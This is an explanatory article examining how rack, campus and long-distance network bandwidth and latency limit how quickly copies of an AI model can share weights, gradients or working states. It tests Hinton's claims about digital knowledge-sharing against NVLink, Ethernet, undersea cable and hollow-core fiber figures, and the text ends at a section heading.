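# Physical network limits on communication among AI instances across datacenters

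## What AI instances could send each other, and why distance might matter

Copies of an AI model can exchange information only over the networks that connect the machines they run on, and those networks vary widely in speed. Chips in one rack can exchange trillions of bits a second. Fiber between distant datacenters carries far less per chip and adds a delay at least as long as light takes to travel between them. These limits matter for the common idea that copies of an advanced AI could pool their knowledge far faster than any group of people can. That may be true for copies in one building but only partly true for copies on different continents.

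Its best-known advocate is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Thousands of identical digital agents, writes Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, can study thousands of different datasets and then share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. He takes this to be why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In a June 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he put numbers on the comparison. A sentence holds perhaps 100 bits of information, and people are lucky to pass on 10 bits a second, while copies of a model pass on trillions. (Other estimates put speech at about 39 bits a second, which hardly matters next to trillions.)

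### Weights, gradients and averaging

A neural network consists of simple connected units, and each connection has a number that sets how much one unit influences the next. These numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. An instance is one running copy of the model, working on its own task. A company that offers a chatbot runs many instances at once, all with the same weights, on accelerators (chips used for AI computation, such as GPUs).

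Training a network means adjusting its weights, and the hard part is knowing which way to adjust each one. In a StarTalk conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton explained this with a network that has to recognize birds. One could change a single weight slightly, check whether the network got better at labeling a photograph of a bird, and keep the change if it did. With a billion weights, each needing many changes, that would take more or less forever. Calculus makes it possible to compute a small increase or decrease for every weight at once. The resulting list of changes is the gradient. It has one entry for each weight, so it is about as long as the list of weights.

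Suppose one connection has a weight of 2.4 in two copies of the network, which have just processed different data. Training on that data would raise the weight to 2.5 in the first copy and lower it to 2.38 in the second, so both copies adopt the average, 2.44. After every other weight is averaged the same way, the copies are identical again, and each has benefited from data it never processed. Hinton sometimes speaks of averaging weights and sometimes of averaging weight changes. These are equivalent for copies that started from the same weight *w*, because the average of *w + a* and *w + b* is *w + (a + b)/2*.

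The copies must start with the same weights. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast conversation with Joel Hellermark, Hinton describes copies that start this way, learn a tiny bit, and then share again. Two networks that started from different random weights might recognize birds equally well but have their beak detectors in different places, so averaging them connection by connection would usually ruin both. Copies that started alike can drift toward the same problem if they learn separately for too long. How long they can do so has to be determined by experiment, and much of the case for spreading training over several sites depends on the answer.

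Hinton's argument also depends on digital hardware, which can run exactly the same model on physically different machines. He told Hellermark that he came to appreciate this while trying to design low-power analog computers in his last years at Google. Every piece of analog hardware is a little different, and learning would exploit the quirks of each piece, so the weights from one machine would be useless in another. Brains have the same problem, so people have to share knowledge through a slow process that Hinton likens to distillation, a method of training one network to imitate another. One person produces sentences, and the listener works out how to change their own connections so that they would have said the same. Pietro Perona, a computer scientist at Caltech, drew the same contrast at a panel recorded by CBMM (2023), a research center at MIT. He said that one of the machines' unfair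 advantages is that one can send another what it has learned as a batch of parameters.

Hinton mostly takes the link between the copies for granted, and his estimates of their advantage vary widely. In the Bartlett interview of June 2025, he says digital copies are billions of times better than people at sharing information. The abstract of his Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture, given at the University of Bristol the same month, says they are millions of times more efficient. If people manage 10 bits a second, a factor of a million means 10 million bits a second, which a home internet connection can carry. A factor of a billion means 10 billion, which takes a fast network port on a server. Trillions of bits a second would be a factor of a hundred billion or more, which takes the kind of wiring used inside a rack. Hinton was surely speaking loosely, and there is no reason to think he had particular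 network hardware in mind. Still, the range shows that the size of the advantage depends on the network as well as the model.

In a 2026 interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton also says that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits in total. With 16 bits for each weight, a common format, the total would be nearer 16 trillion. That amount depends on the size of the model and is the same wherever the copies run, but the speed of the link between them determines whether the exchange takes a second or an hour.

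Hinton's figures for speech and for gradient sharing measure different things. The 100 bits in a sentence are an estimate of its information, excluding whatever a listener could have predicted, while the trillion is a raw count of the bits sent. Many entries in a gradient are tiny or reflect accidents of the data that produced it, so each copy may learn far less than a trillion bits from an exchange, and the gap between machines and people may be smaller than the figures suggest. For the same reason, engineers may be able to compress the message a great deal before sending it over a slow link, which would help copies that are far apart.

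### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is the number of bits a link can carry each second. Latency is the time a signal takes to get from sender to receiver, and round-trip time also includes the return. A link can have both high bandwidth and high latency, though people often call both properties "speed".

A van full of hard drives has high bandwidth but long delays. If it carries 1,000 drives of 20 terabytes each to a city five hours away, it delivers 160 quadrillion bits in 18,000 seconds, or almost 9 trillion bits a second. But a one-word question sent by van would take ten hours to get a one-word answer, and a bigger van would not shorten the wait.

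To a first approximation, the time to deliver a message is

*time = latency + (size of message ÷ bandwidth)*

and which term dominates depends on the message. Take an imaginary link between two cities with a bandwidth of 10 billion bits a second and a latency of 30 milliseconds. A long report in plain text, about 40 kilobytes, needs 0.03 milliseconds of transmission on top of the 30 milliseconds of delay, so practically all of the wait is latency. A file of 140 gigabytes needs 112 seconds of transmission, and the 30 milliseconds vanish in the rounding. More fiber would speed up the file and do nothing for the report.

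### Five kinds of message

The 140-gigabyte file is the size of a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Such a model is a convenient standard case because it is large enough to be useful, though it has far fewer than the trillion connections in Hinton's example.

A language model processes text in tokens, fragments that average about four characters in English. It stores intermediate results for every token so that it can produce the next one without processing the whole text again. This store is called the KV cache, after the two kinds of numbers in it, "keys" and "values", and it serves as the instance's working memory for that text. All instances of a model have the same weights, but each has its own KV cache. Hidden states, a related kind of internal data, are the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next.

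The size of a KV cache depends on the model's design. Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose weights are public, has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, that is about 330 kilobytes per token. A token of text takes about four bytes, so the cache is about 80,000 times as large as the text itself.

| Message | What it conveys | Rough size at 70 billion parameters |
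|---|---|---|
| Text | Conclusions, questions, instructions, code | 40 kilobytes for 10,000 tokens |
| KV cache or hidden states | The sender's internal working state for a text | KV cache: 3.3 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens; hidden states: 16 kilobytes per token for one layer |
| Gradient | What one batch of training data implies for every weight | 140 gigabytes, at every training step |
| Merged weight changes | What a copy has learned over many steps alone, for combination with the others' changes | 140 gigabytes before compression, at long intervals |
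| Whole weights | Everything the model has learned | 140 gigabytes, once for each new version or new site |

The items in the bottom three rows are the same size but place very different loads on a network, because the copies send some more often than others. Suppose a training step takes ten seconds. A copy that sends its full gradient at every step, and has to finish before the next one, needs about 112 billion bits a second. If it saves up its changes and sends them once every 500 steps, the average falls to about 0.2 billion bits a second. This calculation doesn't show whether the model learns equally well on that schedule.

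The messages also differ in what the receiver needs to use them. Any model can process text, and so can a person. An instance can use a KV cache directly only if it has the same weights, while a different model needs some way to translate it. Gradients and weight changes are useful only if the copies share a starting point, as in Hinton's account. A site that receives the whole weights needs only suitable hardware and software.

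Text is by far the smallest of these messages, but it can still be useful. On StarTalk, Hinton praised a Microsoft system in which several copies of an AI play different roles, talk to one another, and reach better diagnoses than most doctors do. This system doesn't need trillions of bits a second, because the copies only use text to pool their conclusions on a case. Hinton's main argument concerns a different advantage, which is that copies that average their weight changes carry what they learned into every later case.

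Which of these exchanges are still possible when the instances run at different sites? A site here means one datacenter campus, whose machines share a local network, and co-location means running instances at the same site so that they can use that network. Some exchanges may work between sites only if they happen less often or are heavily compressed, and then the question is how useful they still are. If sites can exchange only text, distant groups of copies are roughly like human organizations that write to each other very fast. If sending weight changes between sites is practical, Hinton's advantage does not require co-location.

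### The argument that fast links would merge minds

Some people think high bandwidth would not only allow efficient learning but also dissolve the boundaries between AIs altogether. The idea is older than today's language models. *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, a 2009 post to a futurist mailing list, applied it to uploads, human minds running as software. According to the post, uploads could connect and share knowledge the way parts of a single brain do. With enough bandwidth, they would probably lose some of their individuality and meld into hive minds, which might also include programs. The change would not be sudden, the post said, partly because joining requires trust, and computer viruses show that a link can carry harmful code.

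*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) suggests that artificial connections between two or more brains might only improve communication or, at the other extreme, might merge the brains into one mind.

In more recent forum discussions, writers apply the argument to AI. They argue that individuals, whether cells, animals or companies, stay separate mostly because the channels between them are narrow and copying is poor. AIs can send each other weights and internal states directly and copy them exactly, so on this view they will tend to merge if nobody prevents it. Even sympathetic writers concede that arguing from fiber capacity overstates the case, since an AI must also be able to use what it receives.

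The forum argument doesn't specify how much bandwidth is enough, and it tends to conflate two kinds of sharing. Copies that average their weights end up with the same long-term knowledge, but they remain separate in that each has its own task and KV cache. A single mind in the stronger sense would presumably need its parts to share working states continuously as they think, which makes latency as important as bandwidth. If each of a model's 80 layers had to wait 30 milliseconds for a message from another site, a single token would take at least 2.4 seconds, regardless of bandwidth. So if the forum argument is right, instances at one site should merge well before instances at different sites do.

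## Bandwidth inside a cluster and between sites

Bandwidth between chips drops most sharply at the edge of the rack and at the edge of the campus. A special network joins the few dozen chips in a rack, but traffic leaving the rack travels over a more ordinary one. At the edge of the campus, hundreds of thousands of chips may have to share one bundle of fibers.

### In the rack and across the site

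Hinton's trillions of bits a second are realistic for a single chip only over the shortest links. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, connects the GPUs in a rack with a network called NVLink. This kind of network is known as a scale-up network, while the scale-out network connects the racks at one site. NVIDIA announced its current GPU, Rubin, with 3.6 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, or 260 terabytes a second for a rack of 72. It has since lowered its targets, as Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, and now lists 3 terabytes a second per GPU and 216 per rack.

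These figures are in bytes (eight bits each) and are totals for both directions. In one direction, a Rubin GPU can send 1.5 terabytes a second, or 12 terabits (12 Tb/s). GPUs of the previous generation, Blackwell, can send 7.2 Tb/s. That generation includes the B200 and the GB200, a module that combines Blackwell GPUs with a CPU.

A GB200 GPU has 9 times as much bandwidth over NVLink, within its rack, as through its network card. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One (2024)*, a study of networks for very large training runs, lists 14.4 Tb/s for NVLink and 800 gigabits a second (Gb/s) for the network card. The NVLink figure counts both directions, while the network card figure counts only one, as network engineers usually do. Dividing the listed figures without halving the first would give a ratio of 18.

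Other companies' chips have links of similar speed. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) reports 6.4 Tb/s per accelerator for Meta's MTIA 300. If that figure counts one direction, as is usual for Ethernet, it is close to Blackwell's. The MTIA 300 uses Ethernet, the same family of standards as office networks, so these speeds don't require NVIDIA's proprietary design. According to *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026), Meta optimized the chip for training models that rank and recommend content, so it is not mainly for language models.

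A GPU communicates with other racks through a network card, whose speed is partly the buyer's choice. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the research group Epoch AI counts 72 ports of 400 Gb/s on a GB200 rack, or one per GPU. Meta installed two of these ports per GPU in its Prometheus cluster in Ohio, for 800 Gb/s, according to *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). In *Infinite scale*, Microsoft reports the same speed for its newest datacenters.

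WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a partner's copy of NVIDIA material, gives 1.6 Tb/s per Rubin GPU, while NVIDIA's current specifications work out to 1.8 Tb/s. The higher figure probably includes a separate 800 Gb/s processor that each tray of four GPUs has for storage and similar traffic, which adds exactly 0.2 Tb/s per GPU. If so, traffic between GPUs in different racks would run at 1.6 Tb/s, between seven and eight times slower than NVLink.

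### Why speed falls with distance

NVLink owes much of its speed to copper. The NVLink spine of a Blackwell rack contains more than 5,000 coaxial cables, according to NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*. Copper cables are cheap and need little power, but electrical signals fade faster at higher frequencies, and at NVLink's speeds they become too weak to read after a couple of meters. This is one reason manufacturers pack 72 hot, heavy chips into a single rack and cool them with liquid. Cable length also matters between racks, so Microsoft gave its Fairwater datacenters two stories, which lets racks sit above one another as well as side by side. Microsoft says the shorter cables improve latency, bandwidth, reliability and cost.

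Beyond copper's reach, a transmitter has to turn the electrical signal into light, and a receiver has to turn it back. Light can travel for kilometers in glass fiber with little loss, but the equipment at each end costs money and uses power. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) reports that the company's older long-distance units used up to 2 kilowatts for 4.8 to 6.4 Tb/s. At that rate, sending everything a Blackwell GPU can put on NVLink would take 2.3 to 3 kilowatts at each end. A GB200 rack uses about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, so the link would need more power than the computing. Newer transceivers, which plug straight into a router, have cut Meta's power use for long-distance transmission by 80 to 90%.

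The third cost is switches. Joining every pair among 100,000 chips directly would take about five billion cables, so each chip instead connects to a switch, which passes its data on. Each switch has a fixed total capacity. The switches that Meta introduced in 2024 handle 51.2 Tb/s, according to Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025), and Sunkad and Baldonado describe a successor that handles 102.4 Tb/s. The successor can serve 128 GPUs at 800 Gb/s each, but only 14 at Blackwell's NVLink speed. A large cluster also needs more layers of switches to connect the first ones, and each layer carries much of the same traffic again.

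Builders economize on the upper layers by giving them less capacity than the machines below could fill, which is called oversubscription. In the network that joins Meta's AI buildings, the typical ratio is about 4.5 to 1, according to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026). If every GPU with an 800 Gb/s connection sent data out of its part of the network at once, each would get about 180 Gb/s. A single GPU could still use its full 800 Gb/s if the others weren't sending, so the loss depends on how many GPUs need to send at the same time, and in training usually all of them do.

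### How one model runs on many chips

The 140-gigabyte model from before fits into the 288 gigabytes of memory on one Rubin GPU. A model with a trillion parameters takes 2 terabytes at the same precision and needs at least seven such GPUs, with little room left for KV caches. Engineers also split smaller models across GPUs to get answers sooner or to train faster. The bandwidth they need depends mostly on where they split the model.

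*Tensor parallelism* splits individual calculations across chips. Each layer of a network multiplies a token's hidden state by large tables of weights. Every chip holds a slice of each table and computes a partial result. The next calculation needs the total, so the chips add their partial results in an exchange called an all-reduce, which leaves every chip with the sum. This usually happens twice per layer.

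With Llama 3 70B's 80 layers and 16 kilobytes of hidden state per token, the chips have to combine 160 sets of partial results, or 2.6 megabytes, for each token. Take eight chips that could process 20,000 tokens a second between them if they never had to wait. In a common form of all-reduce, each of eight chips sends 1.75 times the size of the result. For every second of computing, then, each chip has to send about 92 gigabytes, or 730 gigabits:

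| Link for each chip | Time to send 730 gigabits | Share of time spent computing, if chips idle while sending |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell NVLink, 7.2 Tb/s | 0.1 seconds | 91% |
| Network card, 800 Gb/s | 0.9 seconds | 52% |
| A long-distance link that gives each chip 2 Gb/s | 6 minutes | 0.3% |

The last column is the compute utilization. Real systems do better than this because engineers can often reduce the waiting by sending one result while the chips work on another, but this would not make the last row practical.

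*Expert parallelism* is used for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialized sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to come back. NVIDIA, which sells the network in question, argues that this makes fast communication among all the GPUs critical for models such as DeepSeek-R1. The arithmetic supports that claim. In 58 of its layers, DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to eight of 256 experts. If all eight are on other chips and every number takes two bytes, the round trips add up to about 13 megabytes per token. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the load by sending some of the numbers in one byte and limiting each token to experts on at most four servers.

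*Pipeline parallelism* gives each chip a block of consecutive layers. With eight chips, each would hold ten of Llama's 80 layers and pass on a single hidden state per token. At 20,000 tokens a second, this takes only 2.6 Gb/s, almost 300 times less than tensor parallelism needs. Training also sends about as much data back. However, the later chips are idle until the first pieces of work arrive, and the earlier ones finish first and wait. If engineers cut a batch into 32 pieces for eight chips, each chip is idle for 7 of 39 time slots, or 18% of the time.

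Hinton's example uses *data parallelism*. Each group of chips has a full copy of the model, called a replica, and the replicas exchange gradients only once per training step. Dividing the 112 Gb/s calculated earlier among the 72 GPUs in a rack gives 1.6 Gb/s per GPU, or up to about twice that when many replicas take part in the all-reduce.

Large training runs combine these methods. They generally keep tensor and expert parallelism inside the scale-up network and use pipeline or data parallelism across the slower links outside it. Google divides the work similarly, although its chips have a scale-up network much bigger than a rack. Glenn Lockwood, who collects public information on training across several clusters, notes that Google trained Gemini on groups of 4,096 chips. Each group held one replica of the model, and Google used data parallelism between the groups, some of which were in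 different datacenters.

Much of the bandwidth in a rack carries traffic within single instances. When eight chips run one instance with tensor parallelism, their 160 exchanges per token are internal to that instance, like signals within a brain. Instances in neighboring racks can work together well over a slower link. Comparing NVLink with human speech therefore exaggerates how much co-located instances are likely to exchange with each other, although they could use spare capacity on the same wires if they had a reason to.

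### Fiber over long distances

A glass fiber can carry many signals at once if each uses a slightly different wavelength of light. Links normally use fibers in pairs, one for each direction. In Meta's design for long links between AI sites, a pair carries 64 channels of 800 Gb/s each, or 51.2 Tb/s. That is about as much as seven Blackwell GPUs can send over NVLink.

For links of up to about 3 kilometers, Meta uses fairly simple transceivers, and for links of up to 10 kilometers, it uses a version with longer reach. Both carry one channel per fiber pair. Over longer distances, Meta combines channels on the same fibers, which cuts the number of fibers by a factor of 64 but requires more complex equipment. Past 150 kilometers, the light also needs amplifiers along the way. Meta's first AI links were short enough to do without them. Its engineers call this fortunate because the buildings for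 that many amplifiers would be large and need their own planning permits.

Engineers can't go on adding bits to a fiber forever. The Shannon limit, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, sets a ceiling on the error-free capacity of a channel:

*capacity = width of spectrum × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)*

If the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, each hertz of spectrum can carry at most 4 bits a second. Doubling the signal's power raises this only to about 5 bits. In a fiber, very strong light also distorts itself, so adding power eventually reduces how much data the fiber can carry. *Inside Petal* (Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell, 2026) reports that undersea cables ran up against this limit after gains of more than tenfold in the 2010s, and that the industry then turned to putting more fibers into each cable.

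Meta's transatlantic cables show how capacity has grown. MAREA has eight fiber pairs and carries 200 Tb/s, according to Epoch AI. The newer Anjana has 24 pairs and carries 500 Tb/s. Petal, which Meta expects to open between France and the United States in 2029, should carry 1,000 Tb/s. Rivera Hartling and colleagues say Petal will have 5.5 times MAREA's capacity, which implies about 180 Tb/s for MAREA. IEEE ComSoc's *Meta's Petal Subsea Cable to Bring Petabit-Class Optics to the Atlantic* gives a cable's capacity as the product of four factors: the number of fiber pairs, the light paths in each fiber, the usable spectrum, and the bits carried per unit of spectrum. Petal doubles the second factor by putting two light-guiding cores in each fiber.

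The same formula helps to explain why a fiber pair in Anjana carries about 21 Tb/s, while Meta gets 51 Tb/s on land. The land design uses two bands of the spectrum, and Anjana seems to use one. Correcting for this removes most of the difference, even though Anjana crosses an ocean and the land links are at most a few hundred kilometers long. Ciena, a maker of optical equipment, reports a trial with Meta that sent 800 Gb/s on a single wavelength over 16,608 kilometers under the Pacific. A single-wavelength record is little evidence of how many wavelengths the fiber could carry at once. Still, distance evidently reduces a fiber's capacity much less than the difference between a rack and a continent might suggest.

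The larger difference is whether the fiber is shared. A company can lay its own cable, or it can lease dark fiber, spare fiber that somebody else has laid, and attach its own equipment. In both cases it has the fiber's full capacity to itself. It can also buy an internet connection and share the fibers in the middle with other users' traffic. Epoch AI's example of a business internet connection has 10 Gb/s, about a five-thousandth of the capacity of one of Meta's fiber pairs.

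### Networks in use between sites

Microsoft is linking its Fairwater datacenters, including those in Wisconsin and Atlanta, so that they can train a model together. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that land and power were too hard to find in one place. The company calls the connecting network its AI wide-area network (AI WAN) and has put 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber into it, some new and some bought years earlier for other uses. This mileage does not measure bandwidth, and it is large partly because the industry usually counts every strand in a cable separately.

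Lockwood quotes a speech from Microsoft's 2025 Build conference in which the company's cloud chief, Scott Guthrie, said the AI WAN supports "up to 400 terabits" of network bandwidth. Guthrie didn't say whether this applied to each link or to the whole network, and Microsoft may have added a lot of capacity since then. With Meta's design, eight fiber pairs would be enough to carry 400 terabits.

Meta reports much higher numbers. Its backend aggregation, a layer of large switches that connects the networks of different datacenters, has 16 to 48 petabits a second (Pb/s) between each pair of regions. That is 40 to 120 times Guthrie's figure and would fill roughly 310 to 940 fiber pairs. In 2025 Meta wrote that one pair of AI sites already had twice the capacity of the global backbone it had spent ten years building. These figures also come from the company itself, and they don't include measured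 traffic. But Meta describes the engineering in detail, and the 4.5 to 1 ratio between buildings is consistent with its figures.

Meta's distances are probably shorter than Microsoft's. Meta looked for additional sites close to its existing ones because delay was hurting performance. Even so, it had to buy switches with larger buffers for the longer links. When an overloaded receiver signals the sender to pause, the data already in the fiber still arrives. On an 800 Gb/s channel over 100 kilometers, this can be 100 megabytes.

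A smaller company, WhiteFiber, now sells a link of this kind. It connects two datacenters 83 kilometers apart over 12 strands of leased dark fiber. The company says the link delivers 136 Tb/s, up from 111.2 Tb/s in an earlier test (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). That is enough for only 170 GPUs to use an 800 Gb/s network card at full speed. WhiteFiber markets the two datacenters as a single cluster, which is fair in terms of bandwidth for a few hundred GPUs at each site. With 10,000 GPUs at each site, each would get only 13.6 Gb/s if they all shared the link equally.

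### Bandwidth per accelerator

For most purposes, the important figure is each accelerator's share of a link. The table gives this share for Blackwell GPUs, in one direction, assuming that all of them send at once. Where the number of GPUs is marked as an assumption, readers can scale the result for a different number.

| Link | Total bandwidth | GPUs sharing it | Per GPU | Times slower than NVLink |
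|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink in the rack | n/a | 1 | 7.2 Tb/s | 1 |
| Between racks at one site (Microsoft, Meta) | n/a | 1 | 800 Gb/s | 9 |
| Between buildings (Meta, 4.5 to 1) | n/a | n/a | 180 Gb/s | 40 |
| Between regions (Meta) | 16–48 Pb/s | 200,000 (assumed) | 80–240 Gb/s | 30–90 |
| Epoch AI's proposed network | 6 Pb/s | 110,000 | 55 Gb/s | 130 |
| WhiteFiber, 83 km | 136 Tb/s | 10,000 (assumed) | 14 Gb/s | 530 |
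| Microsoft's AI WAN, using Guthrie's figure | 400 Tb/s | 200,000 (assumed) | 2 Gb/s | 3,600 |
| An undersea cable like MAREA | 200 Tb/s | 200,000 (assumed) | 1 Gb/s | 7,200 |
| Business internet connection | 10 Gb/s | 8 (assumed) | 1.3 Gb/s | 5,800 |
| Slower internet connection | 110 Mb/s | 8 | 14 Mb/s | 520,000 |

The last row shows the setup for a recent training run over the ordinary internet, in which eight B200s shared 110 megabits a second. Each GPU had about 14 megabits a second, roughly 1/500,000 of its NVLink bandwidth but still more than a million times Hinton's figure of 10 bits a second for human speech.

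A small group of GPUs with a good internet connection has about as much bandwidth per chip as a giant campus with its own transcontinental fiber, because so few chips share the line. When every chip takes part in an exchange, this share per chip matters more than the site's total bandwidth. The total determines how long it takes to send a single message, such as a finished set of weights. At 400 Tb/s, 140 gigabytes would take about three milliseconds, plus the travel time.

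### Physics and spending

Some of these limits are physical. Copper can't carry such fast signals across a room, and Shannon's formula gives a maximum data rate for a fiber. A chip also has limited room around its edge for connections, and each connection uses power. These limits explain why the fastest links stay inside a rack, but not why a GPU has 2 Gb/s to another state when it could have 55 Gb/s, or 14 Mb/s when a better internet contract would give it 1 Gb/s.

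Extra fiber costs little compared with the datacenters it connects. Epoch AI estimates that burying a cable costs about $53,000 per kilometer, while the fiber for a 6 Pb/s link, 120 pairs in a casing, costs about $6,700. Once the trench is dug, doubling the bandwidth adds little to the cost of fiber, though it also requires more switches and transceivers. Epoch AI estimates that a hypothetical network of 23 sites across the eastern United States would cost less than 1% as much as building the datacenters. Meta's existing links show that companies will pay for petabit links, at least over moderate distances.

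The laws of physics allow enough bandwidth to connect two campuses 100 kilometers apart at full NVLink speed, though building such a link would be absurd. With 110,000 Blackwell GPUs on each campus, it would need about 790 Pb/s, or 15,500 fiber pairs. At Epoch AI's prices the fiber would cost around $90 million, compared with more than $9 billion for the racks, at about $3 million each. The transceivers, nearly a million at each end, would cost far more than the fiber, probably billions of dollars. NVIDIA would also have to redesign its GPUs, because NVLink can't carry data out of the rack at that speed.

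Adding capacity between sites can take years, even for companies with plenty of money. Meta had to bury new fiber for most of its AI links, and Petal will take about three years from its announcement to its first traffic. A company that already owns long routes, as Microsoft does, can add capacity much sooner than one that has to apply for permits. A signal would still take about half a millisecond to travel between those two campuses, however much fiber connected them.

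## Delay between sites

Anders Sandberg (2003), in *Re: Fermi "Paradox"*, quotes the internet pioneer David Clark, who said that money can cure bandwidth problems but delay is harder to reduce because the speed of light is fixed: "You can't bribe God." Sandberg was discussing planet-sized computers, but the point already matters for two datacenters in neighboring states.

### The minimum delay

In a vacuum, light covers a kilometer in 3.3 microseconds. Glass slows it by a factor of about 1.47, the refractive index of the fiber, so a kilometer takes 4.9 microseconds. Epoch AI rounds this to 5, which gives a simple rule for the shortest possible delay in one direction:

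*delay = length of fiber × 5 microseconds per kilometer*

| Route | Length | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a datacenter hall (assumed) | 200 m | 1 microsecond | 2 microseconds |
| WhiteFiber's two datacenters | 83 km | 0.4 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites | 1,127 km | 5.6 ms | 11 ms |
| Epoch AI's proposed network, full length | 4,800 km | 24 ms | 48 ms |
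| A Pacific crossing | 10,000 km | 50 ms | 100 ms |
| The far side of the Earth | 20,000 km | 100 ms | 200 ms |

The Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. The delay between machines at opposite ends of that route is more than 5,000 times as long as the delay between machines in the same hall.

Real delays are longer because fiber follows highways, railways and coastlines, and because equipment adds time. A route 30% longer than the straight line would add 1.7 ms each way between Wisconsin and Atlanta. Epoch AI allows 28 microseconds for a datacenter's switch to turn light into an electrical signal and back, which is the time light takes to travel 5.6 kilometers through fiber. Across the 23 sites in its proposed network, switching takes 0.6 ms, compared with 24 ms for the fiber. With a thousand sites in a chain, switching would take 28 ms, more than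 the fiber itself. Inside a hall, the fiber accounts for a microsecond, and the equipment usually adds more than that.

Errors also add delay, because the sender has to resend lost data. Epoch AI estimates that one full exchange of gradients across its network would involve about a thousand trillion bits and, on good equipment, about one error. It assumes that each link repairs its own errors and allows 1 ms for the repair, which is the one-way delay between neighboring sites. But a request to resend and the reply would take 2 ms, which still hardly matters. If the sites at the two ends had to handle the repair instead, one lost packet could add 48 ms.

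On the public internet, data also waits in queues behind other people's traffic. Epoch AI assumes a latency of 100 ms for an ordinary business connection, enough time for light in a fiber to travel halfway around the planet.

### Data in flight

A long, fast link contains a lot of data that has left one end and not yet reached the other. The amount is

*bandwidth × delay*

and engineers call it the bandwidth-delay product. At 400 Tb/s, Guthrie's figure for Microsoft's AI WAN, the fiber between Wisconsin and Atlanta would have about 280 gigabytes in it at any moment. That is twice the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model.

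The sender has to keep a copy of all the data it sends until the receiver confirms its arrival, which takes a full round trip. One 800 Gb/s channel on this route needs 1.1 gigabytes of memory for these copies. With less, the sender has to stop and wait, leaving the link idle. TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable delivery, originally allowed 64 kilobytes of unconfirmed data per connection. With a round trip of 11 ms, this limits a connection to about 47 Mb/s, however fast the fiber is. A later extension raised the ceiling to about a gigabyte, which is still slightly too little to fill the 800 Gb/s channel. Engineers can avoid this limit by opening several connections or using another protocol, but the sender still needs the memory. The same need for memory led Meta to buy switches with larger buffers.

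The product is also the message size above which limited bandwidth adds more to transfer time than delay does. On this channel, that size is 560 megabytes. Text messages between instances are far smaller, while a 140-gigabyte gradient is 250 times as large.

### Hollow-core fiber

The one remaining way to speed up the signal is hollow-core fiber, which guides light through an air-filled channel instead of solid glass. Thin glass tubes around the channel reflect the light back in. Microsoft reports that its version carries data up to 47% faster, which lowers latency by about 33%. At that speed, the round trip between Wisconsin and Atlanta would fall from 11.3 ms to 7.7 ms. Almost no further gain is possible, because the speed of light in air is within a fraction of a percent of its speed in a vacuum.

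A company could also use the gain to put sites 47% farther apart with the same delay, which more than doubles the area where it can look for land and power.

For years hollow-core fiber lost too much light to be useful over long distances. Early versions lost 2.5 decibels per kilometer, according to TechSpot, so half the light was gone after 1.2 kilometers. Microsoft and the University of Southampton have since brought the loss below 0.1 decibels per kilometer. At that rate the light loses half its power over about 33 kilometers, a distance that Fierce Network's *Microsoft preps cloud for AI with Corning, Heraeus hollow core fiber deal* also gives. In good glass fiber, which loses 0.14 decibels per kilometer, the light loses half its power over about 21 kilometers.

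Hollow-core fiber's capacity also looks good. In *Real-Time, Fully-Loaded C-band, Low-Latency, Long-Haul Transmission over Hollow-Core Fiber*, Hong, Ali and colleagues (2025) sent signals repeatedly around a loop of about 360 kilometers. The fiber carried 25.6 Tb/s after four laps, or 1,439 kilometers, 20.6 Tb/s after eight laps, and 10.3 Tb/s beyond 6,000 kilometers. Meta gets twice the first figure on land with twice as much spectrum, so over the distance from Wisconsin to Atlanta the two kinds of fiber carry about the same amount per unit of spectrum. One reason for the good capacity is that the light barely touches any glass, which *Hollow-Core Fiber Redefines Long-Haul Optical Networks*, by Hong, Puttnam and colleagues, says reduces the distortion that strong light causes in ordinary fiber. The loop experiment used a launch power of 34.5 dBm, or 2.8 watts. Field results may be somewhat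 worse, because a cable under a highway has splices and repairs that degrade the signal more than a laboratory loop does.

Microsoft began installing hollow-core fiber in late 2022, after it bought Lumenisity, which had found a way to reduce the fiber's losses. About 1,200 kilometers were carrying live traffic when TechSpot reported on the rollout. At a conference in November 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced another 15,000 kilometers over the next 24 months. RCR Wireless News' *Hollow core fiber occasions a paradigm shift in testing* quotes him as saying that production routes were already running. The glass companies Corning and Heraeus have agreed to make the fiber. In April 2026, the cable and connector maker HUBER+SUHNER was still expanding its factories to keep up with Microsoft's plans for more regions, according to TechAfrica News' *HUBER+SUHNER Expands Collaboration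 with Microsoft Azure on Next-Gen Hollow Core Fiber Rollout* (2026). The full 15,000 kilometers would be about 8% of the fiber that Microsoft counts in its AI WAN, if it measures both in the same way.

Epoch AI mentions that high-frequency traders have used hollow-core fiber successfully, but considers ordinary fiber fast enough for training across many sites. Unlike high-frequency trading, a training run generally doesn't lose money when data arrives a millisecond late.

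### One instance at two sites

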